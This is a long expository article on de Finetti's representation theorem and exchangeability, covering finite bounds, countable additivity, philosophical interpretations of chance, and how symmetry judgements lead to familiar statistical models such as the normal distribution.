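Statisticians call the limit random, whereas in the textbook law of large numbers, the tosses are independent with a known chance p, and the proportion of heads tends to that fixed number. Fortini and Petrone explain the difference by imagining that someone first picks the chance from μ and then tosses the coin. Among the endless records that a single chance could produce, the proportion almost always tends to that chance, as in the textbook. But a person who sees only the first n tosses doesn't know which chance produced her record. The limit is random because it depends on the whole record, most of which she hasn't seen, so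 the coin's chance doesn't have to fluctuate.

This also gives the posterior a meaning in terms of tosses. After seven heads in ten tosses, the density 1320 × p⁷(1 − p)³ describes how uncertain a user of Laplace's rule is about the long-run proportion of heads, which she would know if she could see the entire record.

"With probability one" refers to her own probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee how the coin will behave. Suppose she is certain that the chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4 and finds the two equally probable. Her opinion about the tosses is then exchangeable. If the coin gives 60 heads in 100 tosses, her odds in favour of 3/4 are about 3.5 billion to one and her forecast is 0.75. If heads keep coming up 60% of the time, her forecast stays near 0.75 instead of approaching 0.6. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because she gave probability zero to the proportion settling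 at 0.6. For her forecasts to follow whatever proportion turns up, her mixing distribution must give positive probability to every interval of proportions between 0 and 1, however short, as the uniform distribution does.

The companion result completes de Finetti's account of learning from frequencies. He separated two claims that frequentists tend to treat as one. The first is that if a person gives heads the same probability on every future toss, given the record so far, the proportion of heads she expects among those tosses must equal that probability. This follows from arithmetic and does not require exchangeability. The second is that the proportion she expects should be close to the one she has already seen. The companion result supports the second claim when the tosses are exchangeable and the record is long, so she can then adopt the frequentist's estimate while still regarding the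 probability as her own.

### More than two outcomes

For a die, the single number p gives way to six limiting proportions that add up to 1, and μ becomes a distribution over all such sets of six. For measurements such as people's heights, it gives way to an entire distribution F, which one can picture as the shape that a histogram of the heights would approach if the measuring never ended. The formula keeps its form. If A₁, …, Aₙ are sets of possible values, such as "between 170 and 175 centimetres", then

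P(X₁ in A₁, …, Xₙ in Aₙ) = ∫ F(A₁) × … × F(Aₙ) dμ(F),

where F(A₁) is the probability that F gives to the set A₁. The mixing distribution is again unique, and it is now a distribution over distributions.

De Finetti extended his results from events to numerical quantities in three notes of 1933 and stated the general theorem in 1937. In 1955, Edwin Hewitt and L. J. Savage extended it to a large class of abstract outcome spaces, the compact Hausdorff spaces. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) describes the geometric idea behind the 1955 proof. A weighted average of two exchangeable opinions is itself exchangeable, so the exchangeable opinions form a convex set. Its corners are the opinions on which the observations are independent and identically distributed. Any point in such a set is a weighted average of the corners, and the weights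 are μ. The theorem needs some condition on the outcome space, because Lester Dubins and David Freedman constructed a space in 1979 for which it fails, but it holds for the spaces that statisticians normally use.

The general version gives a working statistician much less than she needs. For heights, it does not imply that F is a bell curve or has any other convenient shape, so μ has to spread probability over every possible distribution. Persi Diaconis remarked in 1988 that most people find this hard to do meaningfully. To get a familiar model with one or two parameters, a person must add further judgements about the observations. If the observations come in different kinds, such as men's heights and women's, she may also need a weaker symmetry than exchangeability. De Finetti discussed this case in 1938 under the name of partial exchangeability.

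### Sequences that come to an end

The proof let N grow without limit, and the theorem is false without that step. If an urn holds one white ball and one black ball and both are drawn without replacement, white then black has probability 1/2, and so does black then white. The two draws are therefore exchangeable, but no mixing distribution μ reproduces them. If one did, the average of p² under μ would equal the probability of drawing two white balls, which is 0. Since p² is never negative, p would have to be 0 with probability one. But the average of p must equal the probability that the first ball is white, which is 1/2. Gavalakis and colleagues credit this example to Diaconis.

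A mixture can't reproduce the urn's probabilities. Drawing the white ball makes a second white ball impossible, but a head in a mixture never makes the next head less probable, because it is a sign that p may be high. Nobody could extend this opinion about the urn to a third exchangeable draw either, because every pair of draws would have to show different colours, and that is impossible with three draws and only two colours.

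For two tosses there is a simple test. An exchangeable opinion about two tosses is a mixture exactly when

√P(two heads) + √P(two tails) ≥ 1.

Laplace's rule passes, with a total of about 1.15, and the urn with two balls fails, with a total of 0. Counting white as heads, two draws without replacement from an urn with five balls of each colour also fail, with a total of 0.94. With 500 balls of each colour, the total is 0.9995. The first few draws from an urn come closer to a mixture as the urn gets larger.

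Diaconis and Freedman made this precise in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Suppose that a person's opinion about k observations is part of an exchangeable opinion about n observations, where n is at least k. Then some mixture lies within 2ck/n of her opinion about the k observations, where c is the number of possible outcomes of each observation. Another bound, k(k − 1)/n, holds for any number of outcomes. The distance here is twice the largest difference between an event's probability under the mixture and under her opinion, so the probabilities themselves differ by at most half of each bound.

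For coin tosses c is 2, and the halved bounds are 2k/n and k(k − 1)/2n. If someone treats ten tosses as the first of a thousand exchangeable ones, there is therefore a mixture whose probabilities are within 0.02 of theirs for every event in those ten tosses. For four tosses or fewer, the second bound, which does not depend on c, is tighter. The urn with two balls attains this bound, which is 1/2 when k = n = 2. The urn gives "two different colours" a probability of 1, and every mixture gives it at most 1/2.

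Diaconis and Freedman also showed that the rates at which these bounds shrink can't be improved. The birthday problem illustrates why k(k − 1) appears when there are many possible outcomes. If you draw 23 tickets from an urn of 365 different tickets without replacement, none can come up twice, but with replacement the probability of a repeat is about 0.51, even though 23 is a small fraction of 365.

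These bounds answer much of the worry that the theorem depends on an impossible infinity of tosses. If someone judges an electorate of 40 million exchangeable, their probabilities for every event in a yes-or-no poll of 1,000 voters are within 0.00005 of those given by a single mixture. Wagenmakers and colleagues compare this use of the theorem to standard approximations such as replacing a binomial distribution with a Poisson one, and call infinite sequences useful fictions where they make no qualitative difference. For a poll of 1,000 people in a town of 5,000, the bound is 0.4, which is too loose to be of much use. But the urn equation from the proof is still exact. Its prior is a distribution over the number of people in the town who would answer yes, which somebody could count.

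### What changes without countable additivity

The claim that the proportion of heads converges with probability one is about an infinite sequence of tosses, and its usual proof relies on countable additivity, an axiom de Finetti rejected. Coherence concerns finite combinations of bets, and it implies only that the probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events add up. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012) connects his position to his early dissatisfaction with empirical arguments about probability, which led him to a subjective theory that doesn't need the axiom. One of his objections was that countable additivity rules out a harmless opinion. Someone who considers infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities equally likely, when exactly one must occur, can only give each a probability of 0, and countable additivity would then make the total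 0 instead of 1.

The mixture formula holds without the axiom, because every step in the urn argument concerned a finite number of tosses and the limit at the end was a limit of ordinary numbers. The law of large numbers holds in a weaker form. For any small margin and any probability short of certainty, there is a length of record after which the person is at least that sure that the proportion will stay within the margin over the next thousand tosses, or any other finite number. The same record length works for every such number. Forecasts stay close to the proportion in the same sense. But she can't infer that the proportion will stay within the margin forever.

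A 1930 example by de Finetti shows how wide this gap can be. It allows only endless records in which heads comes up at least once but every result from some toss onwards is tails. For any number n, suppose the 2ⁿ − 1 such records with no heads after toss n are equally probable. For n = 10, the first toss lands heads with probability 512/1023, and the first two both land heads with probability 256/1023. As n grows, these numbers approach 1/2 and 1/4, and in the limit every finite set of tosses has exactly the probabilities of a fair coin. The mixing distribution therefore puts all its weight on p = 1/2, even though the proportion of heads tends to 0 in every allowed record.

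Countable additivity rules this out. One could list the records, and each has probability 0 in the limit, so the axiom would make their total probability 0 when it has to be 1. Fréchet therefore replied that de Finetti's examples were interesting but lost their meaning once one assumed the axiom. De Finetti answered that a mathematician may define a measure as he likes, but a definition of probability has to fit what people ordinarily mean by the word. Cifarelli and Regazzini conclude that strong laws of large numbers hold because of how someone has chosen to extend probabilities from finite sets of tosses to infinite ones, not for physical or objective reasons.

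De Finetti could accept this loss easily, since he thought nobody could have a concrete probability for a limiting frequency anyway. He needed μ only to approximate a person's opinion about the proportion of heads in a long finite run, and it still does. The loss is more serious for people who use his theorem to identify the parameter p with a limiting frequency. In the 1930 example, p is 1/2 but the limiting frequency is 0, so they need an extra premise, countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected.

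## Does the theorem do away with unknown chances?

The representation theorem pairs every exchangeable opinion about an endless run of tosses with exactly one prior over an unknown chance. The pairing works in both directions, so the mathematics can't show whether the opinion or the prior is basic. On the *eliminative* reading, which was de Finetti's, talk of an unknown chance is only a short way of describing an exchangeable opinion. On the *reductive* reading, the chance exists and is the limiting frequency of heads. On the *realist* reading, the coin has a chance of heads whatever anyone thinks, and people judge the tosses exchangeable because they already believe this chance is fixed and the tosses are independent.

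### Chance as shorthand

Philosophers were slow to take up the theorem. Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, found few satisfactory discussions of what it meant. He thought the best, and almost the only one, was R. B. Braithwaite's "On Unknown Probabilities" (1957).

De Finetti proved the theorem to solve a problem that his own view had created. Statisticians describe the tosses of a bent coin as independent events with a fixed but unknown probability, which he called "nebulous and unsatisfactory". Hintikka wondered whether that was fair, because de Finetti had elsewhere given "independent" a clear meaning, "devoid of influence on my opinion". But the tosses of a bent coin are not independent in that sense, since a head raises the forecast probability of a head on the next toss. So even if the word is clear, the statisticians'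 phrase doesn't describe the opinion of someone who learns from the tosses, whereas exchangeability does.

Hintikka also thought that the theorem answered an objection about scientific laws. In 1965, Ian Hacking had denied that it makes sense to bet on general laws, and had cited de Finetti in support. Hintikka replied that de Finetti's results show precisely what such a bet means for a subjectivist. Suppose, for example, that someone's prior puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads, and spreads the other half evenly over the possible values of p. They would give ten heads in ten tosses a probability of 6/11, and a thousand heads in a thousand tosses a probability of about 0.5005. The probability never falls below one half, however long the run. Under Laplace's rule, the corresponding probabilities are 1/11 and 1/1001, and they approach zero as the run gets longer. So belief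 in the law "this coin always lands heads" affects the prices someone would accept for bets on finite runs, and those bets can be settled.

De Finetti did not want to ban the usual vocabulary. He wrote in his 1974 preface, partly reproduced in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, that the proposed definitions of objective probability were useless in themselves but good as auxiliary devices.

Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti’s Gambit*, argues for this position without relying on betting. To reason from tosses to a chance, a statistician needs two assumptions besides Bayes' theorem. One is that, given the chance, no toss carries information about any other. The other is that someone who knew only that the chance of heads was p would believe in heads to degree p, a version of what philosophers call the Principal Principle. Schwarz tests the view that chances are basic features of the physical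 world by imagining that God sets the chance of heads with a dial and then chooses the result of every toss. Any sequence of results is compatible with any setting between 0 and 1, so it is mysterious why the results should be evidence about the dial. The two assumptions guarantee that they are, but someone who holds this view has to accept both without explanation. De Finetti's account needs no explanation, because the "chance" is only the p in the mixture formula, and both assumptions are built into that formula.

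The eliminative reading would mean rewriting a good deal of physics, though. Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms wrote that if people dispense with objective chance, "nothing is lost". Schwarz replies that a strict follower of de Finetti has no beliefs about chances at all, and so can't say that radium atoms have a half-life.

His remedy is to let people keep their beliefs about chance while explaining those beliefs by their opinions about outcomes. The mixture formula contains a distribution over p and a probability for each record given p. Multiplying the two gives probabilities for statements about both chances and outcomes. For example, a user of Laplace's rule can give a probability of 31/64 to the statement that the coin favours heads and will land heads at least once in the next three tosses. She can also agree with the realist that the chance would have been the same if everyone had believed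 something else, since nothing in her extended opinion ties the coin's chance to anyone's beliefs. Philosophers call this position *quasi-realism*. It lets her talk exactly as a realist does without changing her bets on the tosses. Since she and the realist agree about every toss, any remaining disagreement must be about explanation.

### Chance as a limiting frequency

The reductive reading is attractive because the proportion of heads converges, with probability one, to a limit whose distribution is the prior. If the parameter p is just that limit, it is a fact about the tosses.

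By de Finetti's standard, however, the limit is not observable. It is further from observable than a general law, because a single tail refutes the statement that every toss lands heads, while no finite record can verify or refute a statement about the limiting frequency. The identification also needs countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected.

Schwarz adds an objection that doesn't depend on observability. No coin is ever tossed forever, so the limit would have to be the one the coin would approach if it were. He doubts there is any fact about how a coin would land in infinitely many tosses. A world with infinitely many tosses would also be very unlike ours, and it is odd for science to be about such worlds.

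A reductionist could instead define the chance as the proportion of heads in all the tosses that actually take place. It would then be logically impossible to toss a fair coin an odd number of times. The tosses would also no longer be independent given the chance. A coin with a "chance" of 1/2 that is tossed ten times in all must land heads exactly five times. After one head, only four of the remaining nine tosses are heads, so the probability of a second head is 4/9. For a million tosses, the same calculation gives 499,999/999,999, which is practically indistinguishable from 1/2, so the definition works well when the number of tosses is large.

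The reductive reading works best when the whole collection already exists, as with an electorate or the balls in a sealed urn. Hintikka notes that de Finetti contrasted such an urn with a biased coin, apparently because the frequency of each colour in the urn is "an objective fact which can be directly verified". For samples from a large existing population, this reading gives nearly everything a statistician wants from a parameter, and de Finetti had no reason to object to it. But if someone tosses a coin ten times and then melts it down, the tosses are not a sample from any larger existing collection.

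### Which comes first, the chance or the symmetry?

Realists needn't define chance as a frequency. Van Fraassen (1983) writes in *Calibration* that when a physical theory gives an event a probability, people naturally take this as a statement of objective fact and expect frequencies to reflect it. Expecting this is weaker than saying that the probability *is* a frequency.

Some probabilities look objective in this way. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies gives as examples the probability of each face on a carefully balanced die that has shown every face about equally often, and the probability that a particular uranium isotope disintegrates within a year, which anyone can calculate from figures in a physics textbook. Ramsey accepted that such cases involve a second, objective concept of probability. De Finetti tried to use exchangeability to explain them as degrees of belief.

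A realist can ask why someone would judge a coin's tosses exchangeable but not a beginner's free throws. The natural answer is that the coin stays the same from toss to toss and has no memory. Some psychological work supports the idea that beliefs about causes come before predictions. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* describes the most sophisticated forecasters as working out a causal explanation of past outcomes and predicting from it. A gambler has a mental model of the roulette wheel, and a sports fan has a different model of basketball players, whom he sees as trying to score.

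But de Finetti could accept all of this. Someone can hold an exchangeable opinion because they believe that the coin keeps its shape and that earlier results don't affect the thrower's hand. This is a belief about causes, not about a chance p attached to the coin.

Gillies's own objection is harder for de Finetti's view to accommodate, because it concerns when exchangeability is safe to use. He argued that a person should treat observations as exchangeable only if they really are independent, so de Finetti's method relies on the objective notion it was meant to replace. His example is a game called "red or blue". A score starts at zero. At each go, someone tosses a fair coin and adds one to the score for heads or subtracts one for tails. The result is blue if the new score is zero or more, and red if it is negative.

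An onlooker who sees only the colours sees two possible outcomes, as with a coin, but the sequence is far from exchangeable. In the first two goes, red then blue has probability 1/4, while blue then red is impossible, because a first blue puts the score at one and a tail then only brings the score back to zero. Long runs of one colour are normal. In 1,000 goes, the colour changes only about 25 times on average, and the chance that one colour takes up more than nine-tenths of the goes is roughly 40%.

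Suppose the onlooker judges the colours exchangeable and uses Laplace's rule, and the first 900 goes are blue and the next 100 are red. Her probability of blue on the next go is 901/1002, or about 0.90, but blue is impossible. After an even number of goes the score is even, so a negative score is at most minus two, and one more toss can't bring it to zero. Someone who knows the rules can sell her a ticket on blue for 89 cents and be certain of keeping the money. Her prices are coherent, so no one could be certain of profiting from her bets without knowing more about the game than she does.

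Worse, she can't learn from the experience. Given 900 blues and 100 reds, she considers every order equally probable, so she would have expected about 180 changes of colour, but she has seen only one. An objectivist would treat independence as a hypothesis and reject it because of this discrepancy. But her forecasts depend only on the number of goes of each colour, and updating by Bayes' theorem will never make them depend on the order.

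Gillies concluded that objective probabilities seem to exist and that statistics based on relative frequencies helps find them, according to *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014), an online summary of his argument.

### Withholding the judgement

The subjectivist replies that nobody made the onlooker judge the colours exchangeable. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, contrasts de Finetti with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in his early work held that reason requires a person who knows nothing about the order of the results to treat them as exchangeable. For de Finetti, exchangeability was a personal judgement that presupposes knowledge of the situation. On this view, a person is rational if her forecasts fit her assumptions. She is inconsistent if she uses Laplace's rule while denying that the observations are exchangeable,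 but if she sincerely judges them exchangeable and the colours turn out to come in long blocks, she has been unlucky or ill informed.

The judgement is also demanding because it covers what a person would forecast after every possible record. Anyone who would be suspicious after seeing 900 blues followed by 100 reds never had an exchangeable opinion. On this view, Gillies's onlooker has either misdescribed herself or really is someone whom no pattern could surprise.

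People who withhold exchangeability can often accept a weaker symmetry. De Finetti studied *partial exchangeability* for observations that come in different kinds, such as tosses of two different coins, or medical trials with men and women. The person treats the order of results as irrelevant within each kind, but she doesn't treat a result for one coin as interchangeable with a result for the other. If she could toss both coins without end, her probability for a record with s heads in n tosses of one coin and t heads in m tosses of the other is

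∫∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ qᵗ(1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵗ dμ(p, q).

In words, she reasons as if each coin had its own unknown chance and all the tosses were independent given the two chances. Her joint prior μ determines how much she learns about one coin from tosses of the other. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to the coins sharing a single chance and 1/2 to their having unrelated chances, with a uniform prior for each chance. One head with the first coin then raises her probability of heads with the second from 1/2 to 7/12. If she were sure that the chances were the same, it would rise to 2/3, and if she were sure that they were unrelated, it would stay at 1/2. De Finetti thought of this as reasoning by analogy. Huttegger points out that the influence doesn't last long, because each coin's own record soon matters more.

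*Markov exchangeability* deals with results that depend on the one before. Each step in a record goes from heads to heads, heads to tails, tails to heads or tails to tails. An opinion is Markov exchangeable if two records have the same probability whenever they start with the same result and contain the same number of each kind of step. HHTH and HTHH must therefore be equally probable, but HHHT may have a different probability even though it also has three heads. Diaconis and Freedman proved the corresponding theorem in 1980. If the person is also certain that the first result will keep recurring, she reasons as if there were two unknown chances of heads, one after a head and another after a tail. Mathematicians call such a process a *Markov chain*, so her opinion is a mixture of Markov chains.

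With separate uniform priors on those two chances, she applies Laplace's rule to each kind of step. After the 900 blues and 100 reds, she has seen red follow red 99 times and has never seen blue follow red, so her probability of blue is 1/101 instead of 0.90.

Even this opinion does not fit Gillies's game exactly. The records RRRBRRRB and RBRRRRRB both start with red and contain the same steps, but the game produces the first with probability 1/256 and the second with probability 1/128. This is because the next colour depends on the exact score, which the last colour doesn't reveal. A subjectivist who knows the rules can treat the hidden coin tosses as exchangeable and work out her probabilities for the colours from them. One who doesn't know the rules will do well only if she gave such possibilities some probability beforehand. Gillies's example shows that exchangeability is a dangerous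 default, but not that a careful person needs to believe in objective chances, since beliefs about how the colours are produced would have protected her just as well.

### Should a rational person's opinions be symmetrical at all?

The subjectivist reply raises the awkward possibility that a person should never have an exchangeable opinion about anything, because she should leave room for patterns she hasn't thought of yet.

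In the blog post *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz asks what to expect after twenty tosses that alternate perfectly, HTHT and so on. He thinks heads is more likely next, because the coin may well be following a pattern. After a jumbled record of ten heads and ten tails, heads and tails seem equally likely. Exchangeability requires the same prediction in both cases, because the two records contain the same number of heads and tails.

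Even a slight suspicion of a pattern can make the forecasts after the two records differ. Suppose someone uses Laplace's rule but gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the tosses will alternate forever, starting with heads. Laplace's rule gives the alternating record of twenty tosses a probability of 1/3,879,876. After seeing that record, she should put the odds that the tosses alternate at nearly four to one, and her forecast for heads on the next toss is about 0.90, compared with exactly 1/2 after the jumbled record.

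Weaker symmetries don't obviously help. Schwarz thinks a rational opinion is a mixture of many possibilities, including stable chances, Markov chains and fixed patterns, and that such a mixture has none of the usual symmetries. The alternating pattern alone is compatible with Markov exchangeability, since strict alternation is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. But Markov exchangeability also requires HHTHHT and HHHTHT to be equally probable, because they have the same first result and the same number of each transition. Someone who suspects that the coin is repeating "heads, heads, tails" will find the first sequence more probable.

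Schwarz tentatively suggests a repair, which is to list a finite number of simple patterns and divide the person's opinion into a part that covers those patterns and a part that applies if none of them holds. The second part can still be a mixture of independent tosses with an unknown chance, because such a mixture normally gives each endless pattern on the list a probability of zero anyway. The person is then undecided between some deterministic hypotheses and a range of chance hypotheses. This is a sensible description of how people think about coins, and it makes de Finetti's symmetry depend on first sorting the possibilities into patterned and random.

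In the longer essay, Schwarz looks for the source of the symmetry in people's limitations rather than in ideal reason. One candidate for an ideal prior, due to Ray Solomonoff, gives more probability to sequences that a short computer program can generate. It has very few symmetries, and no computer can calculate it. Fifty tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible records, and nobody could store a separate probability for each. But a person could store a *beta distribution* over p, one of a standard family of priors that includes the uniform one, using only two numbers. They would then learn by adding one to the first number after each head and to the second after each tail. Schwarz conjectures that brains do something similar. If so, people reason as though there were chances because their minds represent the world that way, and they mistake a feature of the representation for a feature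 of the coin.

If this conjecture is true, the realist is right that the idea of a chance comes first in people's thinking and the symmetry follows from it, but the chance still wouldn't exist outside their minds.

The economy argument supports compact opinions in general better than it supports exchangeable ones. The Markov forecaster needs only four numbers, but her opinion isn't exchangeable. Real people's opinions don't seem to be very symmetrical either. Studies find that people systematically underestimate how likely streaks are in random sequences. Noor and Payró's *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers* (2026) represents this as a belief that the coin's bias corrects itself as the results come in. No exchangeable opinion about an endless sequence can include this belief, because in a mixture a head never makes the next head less probable.

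Some departures from symmetry may be reasonable. *Bayesians commit the gambler's fallacy* considers someone who knows that two outcomes are equally frequent in the long run but not whether the process is steady, tends to switch or tends to form streaks. In a simple version, she gives equal probability to three hypotheses, on which the chance that each result differs from the last is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. She then gives heads, tails, heads a probability of about 0.138 and heads, heads, tails about 0.112, although both contain two heads and one tail. Her reasoning follows the rules of probability, and she doesn't know enough to treat the order as irrelevant.

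### What the theorem leaves to philosophy

The theorem shows that the usual calculations don't require a belief in objective chances, since a person who denies that chances exist can do the same sums as a realist.

The theorem doesn't explain why frequencies are stable. A realist says that coins keep landing heads about half the time because their chance of heads is about one half. This explanation is limited, since that chance is compatible with any record of tosses and only makes a stable proportion very probable. De Finetti can explain why people *expect* the proportion to stay about the same, but their expectations don't affect the coin, so they can't explain why it does.

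The theorem also doesn't determine who is right when people disagree. Schwarz imagines two scientists whose opinions have such different symmetries that they see the same data but write very different half-lives for radium into their textbooks. Bayesians usually reply that shared evidence brings people with different priors closer together. It does for many priors, but someone who gave the right answer a probability of zero will never reach it. Schwarz would therefore add a rule that some priors are irrational even if they are coherent.

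In *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, Dawid says that de Finetti's logic has influenced him enormously, but he also takes seriously the criticism that the theory needs something further if it is to be more than a branch of psychology. De Finetti would have rejected Schwarz's extra rule, because he held that no experience can prove a coherent opinion wrong. He would have to say that the scientist with the absurd opinion about the half-life has made no error, despite going on to lose many bets.

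## How do judgements about observables lead to a familiar statistical model?

If we assume only that people's heights are exchangeable, we still need a prior over every possible distribution of heights, which Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Modelling*, call "a somewhat daunting prospect". Cifarelli and Regazzini describe a search for further conditions that limit the possible distributions to a familiar family with a few parameters. If we want to start from observables, as de Finetti did, these conditions must concern the heights themselves.

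### From a circle to a bell curve

The statistician Adrian Smith published a condition of this kind for the normal distribution, or bell curve, in 1981. Suppose the first three people in a sample are 177, 170 and 163 cm tall. Someone who judges heights exchangeable considers these three equally probable in all six orders, but may consider 175, 173 and 162 cm more or less probable. Both sets of heights have a mean of 170 and a sum of squared deviations from the mean of 98 (49 + 0 + 49 and 25 + 9 + 64).

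If the three heights are the coordinates of a point in space, all the records with this mean and this sum lie on a circle. Exchangeability requires only that the reorderings of a point on the circle, of which there are at most six, be equally probable. Smith's condition is that all the points on the circle have the same probability density. For larger samples, spheres in more dimensions replace the circle. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, states the condition as a requirement that a person's probabilities stay the same under any rotation of the coordinates that leaves the mean unchanged.

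The model requires judging sets of observations equally probable when they have the same mean and the same sum of squared deviations from it. Bernardo and Smith's informal version mentions only the sum. That would make three heights near 170 cm as probable as three equally spread heights near 170 km, and no probability distribution can be that even over an infinite range.

Smith proved that if an infinite sequence is exchangeable and meets this condition for samples of every size, there is a distribution Q over two numbers, μ and σ², such that

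p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ N(x₁ | μ, σ²) × … × N(xₙ | μ, σ²) dQ(μ, σ²),

where N(x | μ, σ²) is the normal density with mean μ and variance σ². The person therefore reasons as if the heights were independent draws from a bell curve with unknown mean and variance. These two parameters are the limits that the sample mean and the sample variance approach as measuring continues, and Q is her prior.

The bell curve is easiest to derive when the centre is known to be zero, as with the errors of a well-adjusted instrument. The condition is then spherical symmetry, which *Spherical distributions* (Steerneman and van Perlo-ten Kleij, 2005) describes as a density that is constant on spheres. If two errors x and y are independent, each with density f, then f(x)f(y) can depend only on x² + y², and so can its logarithm, log f(x) + log f(y). If x² falls and y² rises by the same amount, their sum is unchanged, so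 the two logarithms must change by equal and opposite amounts. That is possible only if log f(x) is a straight line when plotted against x², so f(x) is proportional to e^(−cx²), a bell curve centred on zero.

This argument assumes independence, whereas an exchangeable opinion is only a mixture of independent ones. Smith therefore had to show that the symmetry of the mixture carries over to the distributions F inside it. His proof, which Bernardo and Smith reproduce, compares two expressions that are equal only when F is normal. The average of their squared difference over the mixture expands into four terms, two added and two subtracted. The four terms are equal by symmetry, so the average is zero. Since a squared difference is never negative, the difference must be zero with probability one. The calculation uses the symmetry for only eight observations at a time.

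Different symmetry judgements lead to different models. Suppose someone judges the lifetimes of light bulbs exchangeable and thinks only their total matters, so that lifetimes of 300 and 700 hours are as probable as 500 and 500. Bernardo and Smith show that she must reason as if the lifetimes had an exponential distribution, with the long-run average lifetime as its parameter.

For counts, the judgement that "only the total matters" can take more than one form. Suppose a factory has two accidents in two days. One person thinks each accident was equally likely to fall on either day, independently of the other, so the probability of one accident on each day is 1/2. Another thinks the three possible pairs of counts (2 and 0, 1 and 1, 0 and 2) are equally probable, so that probability is 1/3. Extending these opinions to any number of days and accidents leads to different models, both of which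 Poirier includes in a longer list.

| Observations | Judgement about any number of them | Model | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetimes | Given the total, all ways of dividing it are equally probable | Exponential | Long-run average |
| Daily accidents | Given the total, each accident is equally likely to fall on any day | Poisson | Long-run average |
| Daily accidents | Given the total, all lists of daily counts are equally probable | Geometric | Long-run average |
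| Waits for a bus | Given the longest, the others are independent and spread evenly below it | Uniform from 0 to θ | Limit of the longest wait |

### When a summary is enough

A forecaster can also arrive at a model by judging which details of the data would not affect her predictions. A summary of the data has *predictive sufficiency* if someone who knows it and the number of observations would not change her forecasts on learning the individual results. For exchangeable coin tosses, the number of heads is such a summary. For heights, exchangeability implies only that she can ignore the order. She needs a further judgement to replace the individual heights with their mean.

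Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini (2000), in *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models*, prefer this starting point because people can always state forecasts of observable things, which they think is not true of priors. Their main theorem gives conditions under which a sufficient summary leads to a model with a parameter. As the data accumulate, the summary approaches a limit θ, and the forecast for the next observation approaches some distribution F. If nearly equal summaries always produce nearly equal forecasts, then any two endless records whose summaries approach the same θ must lead to the same F. So θ determines F and acts as the model's parameter, and the prior is the person's initial distribution for the limit of the summary.

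Fortini and Petrone, who give a simpler version of the theorem, call the requirement about nearly equal summaries a "robustness" requirement. Without some such requirement, someone could encode a whole list of heights in the digits of a single number. That number would be a sufficient summary for everyone, but it would be no simpler than the list.

A normal model with known variance shows the theorem at work. Suppose the measurements have variance 1 and unknown mean μ, and the prior for μ is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. After n observations with sample mean x̄, the posterior for μ is normal with mean nx̄/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). The next observation varies around μ with variance 1, so its predictive distribution is normal with

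- mean n/(n + 1) × x̄;
- variance 1 + 1/(n + 1) = (n + 2)/(n + 1).

Before any observations, the forecast has mean 0 and variance 2. After four observations that average 1.5, both the mean and the variance are 1.2. After 99 observations with the same average, the mean is 1.485 and the variance is 1.01. The forecast depends on the data only through the number of observations, n, and their average, x̄. Its mean is the average of the observations after adding one imaginary observation of 0 to them.

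Someone who knows only these forecasts, and has never heard of μ, can recover both the original model and its prior. As n grows, n/(n + 1) and the variance both approach 1, so the forecast approaches a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the limit of x̄. This is the original model with the limit of x̄ in place of μ. Before any data, the forecasts also imply that the mean of the first n observations is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1/n. As n grows, this distribution approaches the standard normal, which was the prior for μ.

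Exchangeability also limits which forecasts she can choose. Suppose she wants every forecast to be normal, with a mean that depends on the sum of the past observations and a variance that depends only on their number. Fortini and colleagues show that once she chooses the mean and variance of the first observation and the correlation between any two, exchangeability fixes all the later forecasts. In the example, that correlation is 1/2.

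For continuous measurements, and under some regularity conditions, Fortini and colleagues show that predictive sufficiency of the mean leads to an *exponential family*, a set of densities of the form γ(x)e^(α + βx), where β is the parameter and α makes the total probability 1. The function γ is not yet determined, so predictive sufficiency alone does not lead to the normal model, just as the total number of accidents did not determine how they fell across the days. To reach the normal model with variance 1, they add a condition on β, which amounts to judging that the long-run variance will be 1 whatever the long-run mean is.

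The summary can also be a maximum instead of an average. Suppose a bus runs at regular but unknown intervals and a passenger arrives at random times. She might use only the longest of her past waits to predict the next one, because a wait of 12 minutes proves that the interval is at least 12 minutes. In one version of an example from Fortini and colleagues, she has waited eight times, and her longest wait was 12 minutes. She gives probability 9/10 to a next wait of 12 minutes or less, spread evenly over that range, and 1/10 to a longer one. The parameter is the limit that her longest wait approaches over many trips, which is the interval between buses.

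### Shared likelihoods, separate priors

These results also explain how people with different opinions can use the same model. Everyone who judges heights exchangeable and accepts Smith's condition arrives at normal distributions with unknown mean and variance. They therefore share a likelihood and can differ only in their priors. Poirier describes them as looking at the world through a common "parametric window".

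Suppose two people accept the normal model with variance 1, but one has a standard normal prior for μ and the other has a normal prior with mean 5 and variance 1. After four measurements that average 1.5, the first person expects the next one to be about 1.2, and the second expects about 2.2. They still agree that these measurements are about 1.65 times as probable if μ is 1.5 as if μ is 1. After 99 measurements with the same average, their forecasts are 1.485 and 1.535.

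Dawid called such models "intersubjective" in 1982. For a subjectivist, a likelihood looks more objective than a prior only because more people share the judgements behind it.

### Does anyone really judge this way?

In one record of ten heights, five people are 173 cm tall and five are 167 cm. In another, nine people are 169 cm tall and one is 179 cm. Both records have a mean of 170 cm and a sum of squared deviations of 90 cm², so anyone who accepts Smith's condition must find them equally probable, each in its given order. But someone who expects an occasional very tall person, or a recording error, would disagree. She might use a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the bell curve. If it is centred on 170 cm with a scale of 3 cm, the record with the one tall person is about 55 times as probable as the other.

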